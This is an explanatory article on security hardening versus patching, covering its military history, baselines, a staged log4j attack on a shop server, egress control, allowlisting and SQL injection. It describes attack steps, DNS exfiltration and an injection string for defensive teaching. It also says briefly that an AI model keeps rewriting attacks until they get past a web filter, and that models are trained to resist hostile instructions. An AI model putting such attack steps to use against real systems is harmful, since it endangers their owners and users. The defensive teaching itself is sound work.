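# Security hardening: protecting whole systems rather than fixing individual flaws

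## What is hardening, and how does it differ from patching?

Security hardening means changing a computer system's design, code or settings so that attacks on it fail or achieve less, whichever flaw the attacker uses. Patching corrects a specific flaw after someone finds it, when the developer writes a fix and everyone who runs the program installs it. Hardening doesn't require knowing what the flaw is. For example, switching off an unused network service protects against every flaw in that service, including those nobody has found yet.

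The distinction between hardening and patching dates from American military studies of the early 1970s. It has become urgent again because AI systems now find flaws in large numbers, and defenders disagree about whether to patch faster or to harden systems so that a single flaw matters less.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner forbids. Many flaws, such as a misplaced button, are not vulnerabilities. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and writing one can take considerable skill even after the flaw is public. The attack surface is the set of all points where an attacker can send input to a system or take data from it. An online shop's attack surface includes its search box, login page and payment interface, as well as any remote-administration port that someone opened and forgot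 to close.

Cryptosmith's *Life Cycle of a Security Bug* describes the usual sequence. People deploy a program, someone finds a flaw in it, someone works out how to exploit the flaw, criminals use the exploit, the developer publishes a patch, and careful users install it. The outcome is often better, because many researchers report flaws privately and give the developer time to prepare a patch. Even then, a machine stays exposed until its owner installs the patch, so patching includes both writing the correction and the slower work of installing it on every computer that needs it.

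Patching doesn't help with a flaw that nobody has reported. In *The Day After the Zero-Days*, Niels Provos (2026), a security engineer with thirty years in the field, describes a bug he introduced in November 1998, when he added a feature to the networking code of the OpenBSD operating system. The code compared two numbers incorrectly, so an attacker who sent the right sequence of values could crash the whole machine. OpenBSD's developers review their code with unusual care, and Provos had reviewed this part himself, but the bug remained in the code for twenty-seven years, until Anthropic's Mythos, an AI system, found it in April 2026. An administrator who had installed every OpenBSD patch on the day of its release would have run the flawed code all that time.

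### Two questions a defender can ask

Security teams usually ask which flaw they must fix. The answer is a list that staff can rank, assign and cross off, but it includes only the flaws people already know about. Alex Gaynor, a security engineer who works for Anthropic, considers the number of vulnerabilities in a body of code one of the hardest things to establish. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor points out that a team can count the known flaws it hasn't yet fixed but can only extrapolate from the past to estimate how many remain undiscovered, and that a new discovery technique can make that estimate worthless overnight.

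Provos proposes asking instead what an attacker could do after finding *any* flaw. His main example is log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. In December 2021 attackers learned that if they sent a server specially written text and log4j recorded it, the server would contact a computer they chose and load a program from it.

A defender asking the first question finds and updates every copy of log4j in the organisation, including copies inside products bought from other companies. A defender asking the second looks at the attack's next step and asks why a production server can open connections to arbitrary internet addresses, since most have no need to. Egress control prevents this step by blocking all outbound connections except those on an approved list. According to Provos, every log4j break-in that mattered depended on the server reaching out to fetch something further,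 so egress control would have blunted the attack even on an unpatched machine. He gives no count of cases to support "every", but the mechanism is sound, and the same rule would hamper attacks on similar flaws in components that nobody is worrying about yet.

Some hardening measures help keep attackers out by leaving fewer places to send hostile input, as removing an unused service does. Others limit what an intruder can reach after getting in, which is mostly what egress control does.

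### What the word covers

People use the term "hardening" inconsistently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose definitions much of the industry borrows, defines it in Special Publication 800-152, a document about systems that manage cryptographic keys. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, quotes that definition in its glossary, which describes hardening as a process for eliminating a means of attack "by patching vulnerabilities and turning off nonessential services" (OpenSSF, 2025). Under this definition, patching is one of the two parts of hardening. OpenSSF considers the definition too narrow and prefers to include any process that reduces vulnerabilities or risk, even if it doesn't entirely eliminate a means of attack.

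Another entry in NIST's glossary, *proactive cyber defense*, refers to managing and hardening devices and networks "according to known best practices" and doesn't mention patches. At one extreme, *Windows of Vulnerability*, a study of incident records from the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of attacks, calls a system "hardened" when its owner has installed all security corrections, "usually patches", and "vulnerable" again as soon as one is missing. By that definition, the OpenBSD machine with the undiscovered crash bug would have counted as hardened for twenty-seven years.

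Here, "hardening" is used in a narrow sense to mean changes that make attacks fail or achieve less, whichever flaw they use. "Patching" means changing software to remove one identified flaw, and installing that change wherever the software runs. Keeping the two separate makes it possible to compare them. If a figure for the share of attacks stopped by hardening also includes patches, it can't show whether an organisation should spend its next month on patching or on something else.

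Even in the narrower sense, people apply the word "hardening" to three different objects, most commonly a deployed system. An administrator takes software that somebody else wrote, usually without being able to alter the software itself, and changes its settings and surroundings, such as which services run, who may log in, and what the machine may connect to. Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* describes this as securing flawed software with "boxes, bubble wrap, and duct tape". The description is unflattering, but it accurately reflects the division of labour between developer and administrator.

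Developers also harden code. A simple method is to turn on compiler options that insert extra checks into a program, and OpenSSF points readers to a guide to such options for C and C++. Developers can also make the larger change of restructuring a program so that a whole vulnerability class, a group of flaws with the same cause, can no longer occur.

In its newest use, hardening means training an AI model on examples of attacks so that it resists hostile instructions in the material it reads. This only loosely resembles the older senses of the word. A working firewall blocks a forbidden connection every time, whereas training only makes the model less likely to obey a hostile instruction, and an attacker can keep rewording the attack.

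### Where the idea comes from

During the 1960s engineers developed systems that let several people use one large computer at once from separate terminals, and by 1967 American government installations were buying them in growing numbers. On a shared US military computer, a user cleared for routine documents might reach secret ones. In 1967 the Advanced Research Projects Agency organised a task force chaired by Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. Its findings, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), are usually called the Ware report.

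The task force's first conclusion was that security is "a system design problem" in which hardware, software, communications, staff and procedures all have to contribute, and software safeguards alone are not enough. Its reasoning about flaws still holds. Operating systems are too large to test under every set of conditions, and the task force thought the gravest risk lay in loopholes that the designers had not foreseen and that a patient attacker might look for. For people working inside the organisation, it proposed isolating each person from every part of the system they had no need to use, a rule that works even when nobody knows where the loopholes are.

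The Ware report also contains most of what people now mean by defence in depth, the use of several protections so that the failure of one doesn't give the attacker everything. The Defense Science Board task force wanted a fallback set of safeguards, independent of the main set, in case the main set failed. Independence is hard to achieve, and the benefit of a second protection depends on it. Suppose two protections each miss one attack in ten. If they fail for unrelated reasons, one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if a single flaw disables both, the figure is still one in ten. The task force warned designers always to allow for a protection and the check on that protection failing together. It also warned that small weaknesses in unrelated areas, each acceptable alone, could add up to a serious opening.

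Two years later the US Air Force commissioned a second study from a panel of experts under the consultant James Anderson's firm. By then "tiger teams", groups of specialists who try to break into a system to expose its flaws, had attacked standard commercial systems and others supposedly modified to add security controls. No known team had failed to get in. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, concluded that even after owners fix the flaws a team finds, nobody can tell whether others remain. If a team finds no flaws, it may have lacked the skill to find them, so the system's security is still "unknown". Repeated testing and fixing therefore can't show an owner that a system is secure.

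Anderson instead wanted a reference monitor, a single mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson then applied these conditions to a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program that needed to read or write a file had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so requests could go around the check. Counting the operating system itself as the check would not have met the conditions either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it more than once.

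The practice that Anderson criticised later acquired the mocking name "penetrate and patch". The lecture notes in CSUN's *Security Auditing* describe it as repeatedly trying to make the program fail and rushing out an individual patch each time. METU's *Data Protection and Security*, another set of course notes, lists four standard complaints: developers can patch only the problems they know about, and patches often introduce new problems, often treat a symptom and leave the cause, and often go uninstalled. Neither set of notes supplies figures, though the first complaint needs none because a patch is a fix for a known problem.

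Anderson's criticism also applies to much of today's hardening, which defenders of hardening sometimes don't admit. He was equally scathing about adding security to a finished system, and thought it had little chance of making the system secure. In much of today's hardening, an administrator adds restrictions to software whose designers never planned for them. By Anderson's standard, nobody can vouch for a machine that runs a fifty-million-line operating system, however strict its settings. The case for hardening it has to rest on the more modest claim that attacks will fail more often or do less damage, which needs to be tested against evidence.

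General rules for designers arrived in 1975 with Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces their list to an article that Saltzer had published the year before about Multics, an early shared operating system, with five principles in it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, expanded the five to eight:

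- *Economy of mechanism*: keep the design small and simple, because errors that open an unwanted path don't show up in normal use and people have to find them by inspection.
- *Fail-safe defaults*: refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake then locks out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas under the opposite default it lets in an intruder, who doesn't.
- *Complete mediation*: check every access to every object, and distrust shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check.
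- *Open design*: depend on secret keys or passwords, never on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works.
- *Separation of privilege*: where feasible, require two keys in different hands, so that one theft or deception isn't enough.
- *Least privilege*: give each user and program only the access its task needs.
- *Least common mechanism*: share as little machinery as possible between users, since a fault in a shared part can harm all of them.
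- *Psychological acceptability*: make protection easy enough to use that people apply it correctly out of habit.

Edward Glaser, who chaired both Ware's technical panel and Anderson's panel, had suggested the second of these in 1965, so the three documents came from overlapping groups and aren't independent discoveries. The list has still lasted, and Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, showed a university security class the original journal page forty-two years after it appeared.

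Saltzer and Schroeder offered design principles because no complete method existed for keeping flaws out of a system. Every attempt to break into a general-purpose system had succeeded, even when its designers had made security a main objective. They attributed this to the negative character of the task, because a designer has to prevent *all* unauthorised actions, and showing that one particular action fails can't establish that. The principles are lessons from experience for people who must build systems anyway. Least privilege is the clearest example of this approach. Its main purpose, they explained, is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

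Administrators can't tell from a principle alone which settings to change, and most of them never design an operating system. Security baselines, which are published lists of the settings a given product should have, filled that gap from around the turn of the century. The best known are the Benchmarks of the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and the Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs) of the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), while NIST runs a national repository of such checklists. According to *How Hardening Is Reflected in the Different NIST Standards*, by CalCom, a vendor of hardening tools, the checklists both reduce vulnerabilities and lessen the impact of attacks that succeed. Red Hat's *Beyond STIG*, also from a vendor, notes that DISA doesn't assume deep product expertise in the people who apply a STIG. The main contribution of baselines was that experts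 could work out the settings once for thousands of administrators, and an auditor could check the result line by line. But a baseline can't account for what one particular machine is for, and least privilege depends on knowing that.

### Why a hardened system still needs patches

Hardening under these definitions usually leaves the flaw in place. Egress control, for example, doesn't fix log4j itself. If an attacker already controls another computer on the same network, the vulnerable server may be able to fetch the hostile program from there, and a rule restricting traffic to the internet won't prevent that. An owner also can't block every way in. An online shop has to accept input from strangers, so a flaw in its order form stays reachable however strict the other settings are.

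The protections are also software, with flaws of their own. One example is Copy Fail, a vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that the security firm Theori disclosed on 29 April 2026. Many organisations run their programs on Linux in containers, which keep programs apart but share one kernel. According to an explainer carried by Schneier (2026), an attacker who could already run an ordinary program on the machine could gain higher privileges by using the kernel's cryptography interface to alter the kernel's in-memory copy of a file, four bytes at a time. The same exploit worked unmodified on most major versions of Linux. Tools that monitor files for tampering did not detect the change because the file on disk stayed the same.

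Organisations that had followed the standard advice for containers were also vulnerable. The exploit used a kernel request that the default filter allowed, as did the strictest published security profile for Kubernetes, the most widely used system for managing containers. Hardening could have stopped Copy Fail, but only if an administrator had gone beyond the standard advice and added a custom filter that happened to block that interface. Everyone else needed the patch, which the kernel's developers had merged on 1 April but Linux distributors were still delivering when the exploit became public.

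Even the strongest advocates of hardening don't propose abandoning patches. Provos expects tracking and fixing vulnerabilities to continue, but to take a fraction of the effort it does now. Gaynor, who urges developers to eliminate whole classes of flaws, accepts that some vulnerabilities can't be eliminated this way and that better tools can only make them rarer.

Hardening can also make patching less work and less urgent. Red Hat describes just working out which published vulnerabilities apply to an existing system as a significant task, and it grows with every program on the machine. An administrator who removes a program during hardening never has to patch it again. If a program must stay, restrictions around it can give its owner a few days to test a patch that might break something before installing it. Waiting is only as safe as the restrictions are effective, and the standard ones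 gave no extra time with Copy Fail.

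## What does hardening a system involve in practice?

Administrators harden a running system in a fairly settled order. They find out what they have and what matters most, remove what nobody needs, tighten the settings of the rest, restrict what it can reach and run, and then keep checking. The order matters because administrators can't safely block addresses until they know which ones a server has to contact.

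To see what each job achieves, suppose that in December 2021 a retailer runs its online shop on one internet-facing server. The shop is a Java program that keeps its logs with an unpatched version of log4j. The server has to accept requests from customers, query a customer database on the internal network, and contact a payment company over the internet.

### The attack, stage by stage

A typical log4j attack on such a server has five stages:

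1. The attacker sends the shop a request with specially written text in a field that the program logs, such as the search box.
2. Log4j treats part of the text as an instruction to look something up, and the server opens a connection to an address given in the text.
3. The attacker's machine replies with a pointer to a small piece of Java code, which the server downloads and runs inside the shop program.
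4. That code fetches a larger program, saves it to disk and starts it.
5. The larger program connects to the attacker and waits for commands. The attacker can now copy data, collect passwords and try other machines on the network.

The corrected version of log4j ends the attack at stage 2. On the retailer's unpatched server, something else has to end it.

### Listing assets and choosing what to protect

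Hardening starts with an inventory, because nobody can harden a machine they have forgotten about. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government security agency, publishes eight groups of protective measures known as the Essential Eight. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), last updated in November 2023, sorts the detailed rules into three levels of increasing strictness. Even Level One requires an automated search for machines and services at least once a fortnight.

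An inventory of machines also needs to show which ones connect to each other, because later jobs depend on knowing this. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends starting with everything the internet can reach, including remote-access servers and the firewalls themselves. Its *Preparing Your Networks for the "AI Storm"* (2026) then calls for a complete map of connections and data flows for the services whose loss would hurt most. It warns that network staff often can't draw this map alone, because some of the questions are about the business. For the shop server, the map shows only three connections, to customers, the database and the payment company. Once the inventory and map are done, an attacker can no longer rely on a forgotten machine that nobody was watching. The work takes staff time and has to be repeated, because the map goes out of date.

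The next decision is what to protect and from whom. ASD bases its levels on the skill of the attacker. Level One covers attackers who use publicly available methods on any victim they can find. Level Two covers attackers who invest more time in a target and can get around weak login checks, and Level Three covers those who adapt to a particular victim's defences. ASD advises organisations to choose a level of skill to withstand rather than a named enemy, since the same group may use crude methods against one target and advanced ones against another. It also says that Level Three won't stop an attacker who is willing and able to invest enough in the attack.

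Log4j quickly became a Level One problem because anyone could copy the public exploit and try it against every server on the internet. The retailer should therefore expect the attack even if nobody has a reason to dislike it. It most needs to protect the customer database, since it can rebuild the shop's web pages in an afternoon but can't get back stolen customer records.

### Removing what nobody needs

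Removal often takes the least work. The retailer can delete old staff accounts, sample web pages, and unused administration tools that came with the server. ASD requires organisations to remove online services that the vendor no longer supports, and to disable or remove Internet Explorer 11. The Cloud Security Alliance wants the management interfaces of network devices closed to the internet, because an attacker who reaches one may be able to reconfigure the device that is supposed to keep attackers out.

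Removing a component shrinks the attack surface, but the system's owner has to find out who still depends on it. Sometimes the owner discovers a dependency only when something breaks, such as a quarterly report that fails to run.

Most users of log4j could have removed its lookup feature, which few programs needed. In December 2021, many administrators who couldn't update at once deleted the part of log4j that performed lookups, but by then this was closer to patching than to hardening. An owner who had deleted it in 2020, because a logging tool has no reason to contact other machines, would have avoided the whole episode.

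### Applying a security baseline

For the software that stays, the administrator applies a published baseline. An entry in a CIS Benchmark or a DISA STIG gives a setting, a reason for it, a way of checking it and a way of correcting it. Both organisations' baselines for Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a common operating system for servers, contain versions of these three rules:

| Setting | Reason | Check |
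|---|---|---|
| `PermitRootLogin no`, in the configuration of the remote-login service SSH | "Root" is the all-powerful account. If administrators log in under their own names first, the logs show who did what. | `sshd -T` prints the settings in force, and the line has to read "no". |
| `net.ipv4.conf.all.accept_source_route = 0` | Source routing lets the sender of a packet choose its path, which may lead around a firewall. | `sysctl`, followed by the name of the setting, has to print 0. |
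| `noexec` on the temporary folder `/tmp` | Any user can save files there, so nobody should be able to start programs from it. | `findmnt /tmp` lists the folder's options, and `noexec` has to be among them. |

In 1996 Provos demonstrated an attack that used source routing to fool services that trusted certain machines by their network address. Almost nobody needs source routing today, so the rule to refuse it disrupts very little.

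Of the three, only the `/tmp` rule is relevant to the log4j attack. It blocks stage 4 if the attacker's code saves the larger program in the temporary folder and tries to start it there. The attacker can get around this by using another folder, or by sending a script and running it with an interpreter already on the machine. The rule is still worth having because many attacks are automated and don't try another method. However, it breaks some software installers, and much of the trouble with applying a baseline comes from settings that break applications.

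### Cutting privileges

At stage 3 the attacker's code runs inside the shop program, with that program's rights. If the retailer runs the shop as root, the attacker can read every file on the server, switch off monitoring and install something that survives a restart. If the shop runs under its own account, with access only to its own files, the attacker gets those files and little else. Least privilege denies the attacker much of what they want at stage 5, unless they can also exploit a kernel flaw such as Copy Fail to gain higher rights, but it doesn't stop stage 3.

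The same reasoning applies to the database. Many programs log in to their database with an account that can read and change everything. The shop only needs to add orders and look up one customer at a time, and an account limited to those two actions can't export the whole customer table in a single command.

ASD requires human administrators to have a separate account used only for administrative work. With narrow exceptions, that account can't reach the internet, email or web services, and administrators can't use it to log in to the machine they use for everything else. Without these rules, an administrator who opens a hostile email attachment can give an attacker control of every server at once. Administrators have to keep two accounts and switch between them all day. Developers have extra work too, because they must find out which rights a program uses, usually by removing rights in a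 test copy and seeing what fails.

### Dividing the network

On a flat network, where every machine can contact every other, an intruder on the shop server can go on to attack staff laptops, the payroll system and the backups. Segmentation divides the network and permits only the connections that the map shows. The Cloud Security Alliance starts with large compartments, one for each application's machines. It later adds boundaries inside them until each layer of an application can reach only the layers directly above and below it. On the internal network, the shop server could then contact only the database, and only on one port.

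Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the web, gives an example from its own systems in *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026). One of its engineers released an internal tool with faulty settings. Because Cloudflare checks identity and permission on every request to every internal tool, only that tool was exposed. On a flat network, everything else on the same segment would have been exposed too. Cloudflare sells the product that does this checking and doesn't describe the incident in detail, so the case illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often it works.

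Defenders have to choose where to enforce the boundaries. A firewall on each machine is cheap, and Microsoft recommended host firewalls in December 2025 to stop intruders moving between workstations, according to @IT's *「基本を忘れてはならない」 優先すべき4つのセキュリティ戦略をMicrosoftが提言* (2026). But an intruder who gains administrator rights on a machine may be able to switch off its firewall, so the Cloud Security Alliance prefers enforcement below the operating system or through a remotely managed agent.

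Segmentation is probably the most demanding part of hardening. The Cloud Security Alliance expects dividing networks more finely to take years in some organisations and warns that rushing it can break production systems. In companies with complex networks, changing one firewall rule can take weeks or months. Cisco, which sells network equipment, sponsored the Alliance's paper, so its advice to replace old hardware calls for caution. Its warnings about the difficulties are more credible, because Cisco gains nothing from them. The Alliance also warns that once every connection depends on an identity check, the system doing the checking becomes the most valuable target on the network.

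### Restricting outbound traffic

Egress control stops the log4j attack earliest. The retailer's firewall lets the shop server open connections to the database and the payment company and blocks all others. When log4j tries to contact the attacker's address at stage 2, the firewall drops the connection, so no hostile code reaches the server. If an attacker got code onto the machine by another route, the same rule would hinder stages 4 and 5, which also need outbound connections.

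Administrators often miss a gap in this protection. Before a server can connect to a named machine, it has to look up the machine's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. A lookup for a name in the attacker's domain ends up at a DNS server the attacker runs. An attacker could write the log4j text so that the server inserted one of its own secrets, such as the access key to a cloud account, into the name it looked up. The lookup would then carry the secret to the attacker, even if the firewall blocked every connection that followed. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore specifies that egress filtering should cover DNS as well as addresses. The shop server needs to look up only one outside name, the payment company's, and its DNS server can refuse all others.

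The retailer also needs to choose approved destinations carefully. If it approves a large cloud provider's whole address range because the payment company uses that provider, an attacker can rent a machine in the same range, and that machine will be an approved destination too.

Most of the owner's work comes during the rollout. In Provos's account, the owner first surveys the traffic that production systems send, chooses where to enforce the rule, and runs it for a while in a mode that records violations without blocking them. The owner then builds a list of legitimate exceptions and gradually begins refusing other traffic. This used to take a few senior engineers. Provos believes one engineer with AI assistance and a good specification can now do most of it, but he gives no example of a company where that has happened. The system still needs maintenance afterward, because suppliers change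 their addresses and new features need new connections.

### Allowing only approved programs

With allowlisting, the operating system checks each program before it starts and blocks any that isn't on the list. The list may identify programs by a cryptographic fingerprint, by the publisher's digital signature, or by where they are stored. On the shop server, this stops the attack at stage 4 because the larger program the attacker downloads isn't on the list.

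Allowlisting usually doesn't stop stage 3, because the small piece of Java code runs inside Java, which is an approved program. The operating system can detect only that Java is still running. A retailer with allowlisting but no egress control would block the ransomware, but the attacker's code would still run inside its shop software.

Provos gives an example where allowlisting does better. An attacker phones an employee, posing as IT support, and asks the employee to download and run a "diagnostic tool". Allowlisting blocks the tool, however convincing the caller is. This stops attackers from bringing their own tools, but Provos goes too far in calling such attacks structurally impossible, because the caller can instead ask the employee to open a remote-assistance program that the company has already approved.

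ASD applies its allowlisting rule to scripts, installers and software libraries as well as ordinary programs. Level One covers only workstations, and Level Two adds internet-facing servers, so a retailer at Level One wouldn't have had allowlisting on the server that log4j exposed. Servers are an easier place to start because they run the same few programs for months. A developer's laptop runs new programs every day, and somebody has to approve each one.

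### Replacing passwords with hardware keys

A password is a secret shared by the user and the website, so a fake login page can collect it. A hardware key is a small device that holds a secret that never leaves it. To log a user in, the website sends a random challenge. The browser adds the address of the site the user is visiting, and the key signs the result. If the user is on a fake site, the signature is tied to the fake site's address, so the real site rejects it even if the user hasn't noticed the fake.

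According to Provos, Google began introducing hardware keys for its staff around 2010 and, by its own count, has since had no employee's login stolen by phishing, the use of fake messages and pages to collect credentials. Codes from a phone app are weaker because a fake page can ask for the code and pass it to the real site within seconds. ASD accepts a password combined with such a code at Level One, although one aim of its last revision was wider use of phishing-resistant methods (ASD, 2023).

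Hardware keys would not have interrupted the log4j attack at any of its five stages, because the attacker never logs in. They would help afterwards if the attacker found a staff password on the server and tried it elsewhere. They also don't protect the token that a website stores in the browser after a login, which ASD expects Level Three attackers to steal instead. The owner pays for the devices, for a way to readmit people who lose them, and above all for changing older systems that can handle only passwords.

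### Testing, and keeping settings from drifting

Restrictions that nobody has tested may not work. A tester on the shop server can try to connect to an outside machine that the retailer owns, look up an outside domain name, and start a program that isn't on the allowed list. All three attempts should fail. The test doesn't require a flaw in log4j or any other software, so it is much easier to repeat than a search for vulnerabilities.

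Cloudflare tests its own network on the assumption that someone has already broken in. Its specialists work out how far an attacker could get with one stolen identity or credential, and after each design change they run the same scenario again to confirm that it closed the gap. An organisation that does this needs people skilled at attacking systems and must be willing to act on what they find.

Settings also change after the test. An administrator opens a port to fix an outage and forgets to close it, or a new server goes live without the old one's firewall rules. Owners can guard against this drift by having software compare each machine with the baseline every night and report differences, or by regularly rebuilding servers from a stored description instead of repairing them by hand. Rebuilding makes emergency fixes slower, because an urgent change made by hand disappears at the next rebuild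 unless someone also adds it to the description. After the episode with the misconfigured tool, Cloudflare made new internal applications unreachable until someone writes an access policy for them.

### What would still succeed

Some attacks on the shop server would get past all these restrictions. The most important is theft of data that the shop program can already read. Suppose a different flaw let an attacker send hostile code inside the request itself, so the server didn't have to fetch anything. The code would run inside the shop program, with the program's access to the database. It could look up customers one at a time and return their records in the web pages the shop sends to the attacker's browser. A rule against new outbound connections wouldn't stop this, because the pages travel over a connection that the attacker opened from outside. The attack also wouldn't need to start an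 unapproved program, and its database queries would be the same kind the shop normally makes. A cap on the number of records per hour would slow the theft but not prevent it.

Some variants of the log4j attack get around partial restrictions. Newer versions of Java blocked the code download in stage 3 by default, so attackers instead sent data that misused code already in the program. This still needed the connection in stage 2, but no download. A firewall that refused every unapproved connection would have stopped it, but one that blocked only web downloads would not. A related log4j flaw, discovered the same month, let attackers crash the program with carefully written text, so an attacker who only wanted to close the shop needed no connection at all.

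Defenders can also screen requests before they reach the server. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends putting a filter that does this, called a web application firewall, in front of every internet-facing application. Cloudflare, which sells these filters, acknowledges that an AI model that has detected one will keep rewriting its attack until something gets through. For requests between programs, Cloudflare recommends defining what a valid request looks like and refusing the rest. This works well for an order number but poorly for a search box, where customers may legitimately type almost anything.

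### Security invariants

Provos calls the strongest of these restrictions "security invariants". An invariant is "a machine-enforced constraint applied consistently across an infrastructure", and it impedes at least one step of an attack without anyone having to make a security judgment about the incident. His main examples are hardware keys, egress control and allowlisting, and he estimates that these would have impeded about 65 per cent of the breaches he examined. He also includes memory tagging, a processor feature.

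The definition excludes much of what companies buy and do for security. A written policy against running unknown programs isn't an invariant, because no machine enforces it. An egress rule on forty of fifty servers isn't one either, because an intruder can use one of the other ten. Alerts that an analyst has to read and judge don't meet the last part of the definition.

In *AI Invariants Part 1*, the research firm Securosis takes the stricter view that an invariant has no exceptions, even for the company's founder. It says designers should shape the rule so that anything that seems to need an exception can work within it. Provos's rollout of egress control includes an exception list, which is compatible with this view if the list is part of the rule, so that the firewall enforces it and everyone can see what is on it. Excusing a server from the firewall altogether would violate the invariant.

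Provos's strongest measure against misuse by insiders is Context-Aware Data Access. It is used mainly in customer support, which many companies outsource to contractors. Traditionally, the contractors' staff could look up any customer and were trusted to do so only when necessary. Under Provos's rule, a support worker can open a customer record only if it is attached to an open ticket assigned to that worker, and a separate system confirms that the ticket exists and is current. Someone who steals the worker's account can therefore reach only the records attached to that worker's current tickets.

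His example of what happens without such a rule is the break-in at Twitter in July 2020. Attackers talked their way into an internal administration tool that could act on any user's account, and used it to hijack over 130 prominent accounts for a Bitcoin fraud.

The rule depends heavily on the ticket system, because an attacker who can open a ticket in a customer's name and have it assigned to the stolen account will pass the check. Work that needs many records at once, such as looking for patterns of fraud, also needs a separate arrangement. The same idea could still limit the theft that would succeed on the shop server. If the database released a customer's record only with proof that the customer had just logged in, the hostile code inside the shop program could get only the records of customers who were shopping at the time. Provos doesn't propose this, and a retailer would have to rebuild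 part of its shop to do it.

### What official lists put first

The Essential Eight consists of patching applications, patching operating systems, multi-factor authentication, restricting administrator privileges, application control (ASD's name for allowlisting), restricting Microsoft Office macros, hardening user applications such as browsers, and regular backups. It includes two of Provos's three main invariants in some form, but not the third, egress control. Provos's list omits backups, which matter when prevention fails and an attacker destroys data.

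Patching accounts for two of the eight headings in ASD's model but 17 of the 48 rules at Level One, though a few of those 17 concern finding machines or removing unsupported software. An online service with a critical flaw or a working exploit must be patched within 48 hours of the patch's release. Level One would therefore have required the shop server to be scanned daily for missing patches and updated within two days. None of the other rules would have interrupted the attack between stages 2 and 4 during those two days, because they mostly concern staff workstations, user logins and human administrators.

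ASD is also more lenient about exceptions than Provos or Securosis. An organisation can still qualify for a level if it documents and approves an exception and adds some compensating protection. Even so, few Australian government bodies have reached the level the government requires of them. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) reports that 22 per cent had reached Level Two overall. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026) compares this with 15 per cent the year before and 25 per cent in 2023, and reports ASD's explanation that it had made the Level Two rules stricter in November 2023. The figures therefore can't show whether the agencies' security improved or worsened between 2023 and 2025, only that most were still short of the standard.

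This moving target was one reason for replacing the list. Another was that ASD had designed the Essential Eight for computers on an organisation's own premises, before most organisations used cloud services, as ASD's Chris Horlyck explained in iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. On 15 October 2026 ASD launched its successor, ASD Essentials, which has separate chapters for office IT, industrial control equipment and cloud services. The Essential Eight stays in force for now, and government agencies will be assessed against both next year.

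The new framework changes the order of work, putting identity services and the devices that connect a network to the internet first, before business systems and staff laptops, according to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*. This resembles the Cloud Security Alliance's advice to work from the outside in. It also shifts attention from employees' desktops, where macros and browser settings matter, towards the kind of machine that log4j exposed.

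ASD Essentials partly moves away from invariants by setting outcomes and letting each organisation choose how to achieve them. Each area gets a separate rating, which must be based on evidence such as independent tests. Organisations can now meet the standard with measures that suit cloud services, which was awkward under the old rules. But judging whether an organisation has achieved an outcome takes skill and time, whereas an assessor can check in a minute whether a setting equals 0. The head of the Australian Computer Society, quoted in Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), warned that the guidelines would only be as good as the people carrying them out. Australia has just over 400 registered government security assessors, who work mainly for governments and large companies.

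## How can software be changed so that a whole class of flaws stops mattering?

Developers can ban the coding pattern that produces a class of flaws, so that nobody can write another one. They can also leave the flaws in place and add checks that stop attackers from exploiting them. A third option is to split the program into parts with different privileges, so that an attacker who takes over one part gains little.

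### Banning a pattern: SQL injection

Most online shops query their databases in a language called SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form and the database runs part of it as a command. The flaw comes from code that builds the command by joining pieces of text:

```
sql = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" & email & "'"
```

A customer who enters `ana@example.com` gets Ana's orders. If someone enters `x' OR 'a'='a` instead, the quotation mark after the x closes the address early, and the database treats the rest as a condition:

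```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every order in the shop. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the customer's text separately:

```
SQLExecute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", Array(email))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the data. The database determines the command's structure without using what the customer typed, so the hostile text is treated as an odd email address that matches no orders.

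Gaynor once helped a team whose program had this flaw in every query. The program was an old website with a few hundred thousand lines of VBScript, and each page had its own code for connecting to the database. The site also had cross-site scripting throughout, a similar mistake in which text from one visitor runs as code in another visitor's browser. The two classes made up more than 90 per cent of its vulnerabilities. The developers wrote the `SQLExecute` function and moved every query to it, many by automatic search and replace, instead of reviewing the queries one at a time.

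A developer could still join strings and pass the result to the new function, so the team added a rule that code may query the database only by calling `SQLExecute` with a string literal (fixed text in the source code). A program checks every submitted change. It accepts `SQLExecute("SELECT ...", ...)` and rejects `SQLExecute(sql, ...)`, where `sql` is a variable that might contain anything. The check is easy to write because it doesn't have to determine whether a query is dangerous. It also rejects some harmless code, so a developer who wants to let customers sort orders by price or by date may have to write out both queries in full.

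Gaynor says the work took a week or two, fixed thousands of vulnerabilities and kept them from coming back. This is one engineer's recollection of an unnamed project. The queries were repetitive enough for search and replace to handle many of them. A program with more varied queries would take longer, but the rule would give the same protection once the work was done.

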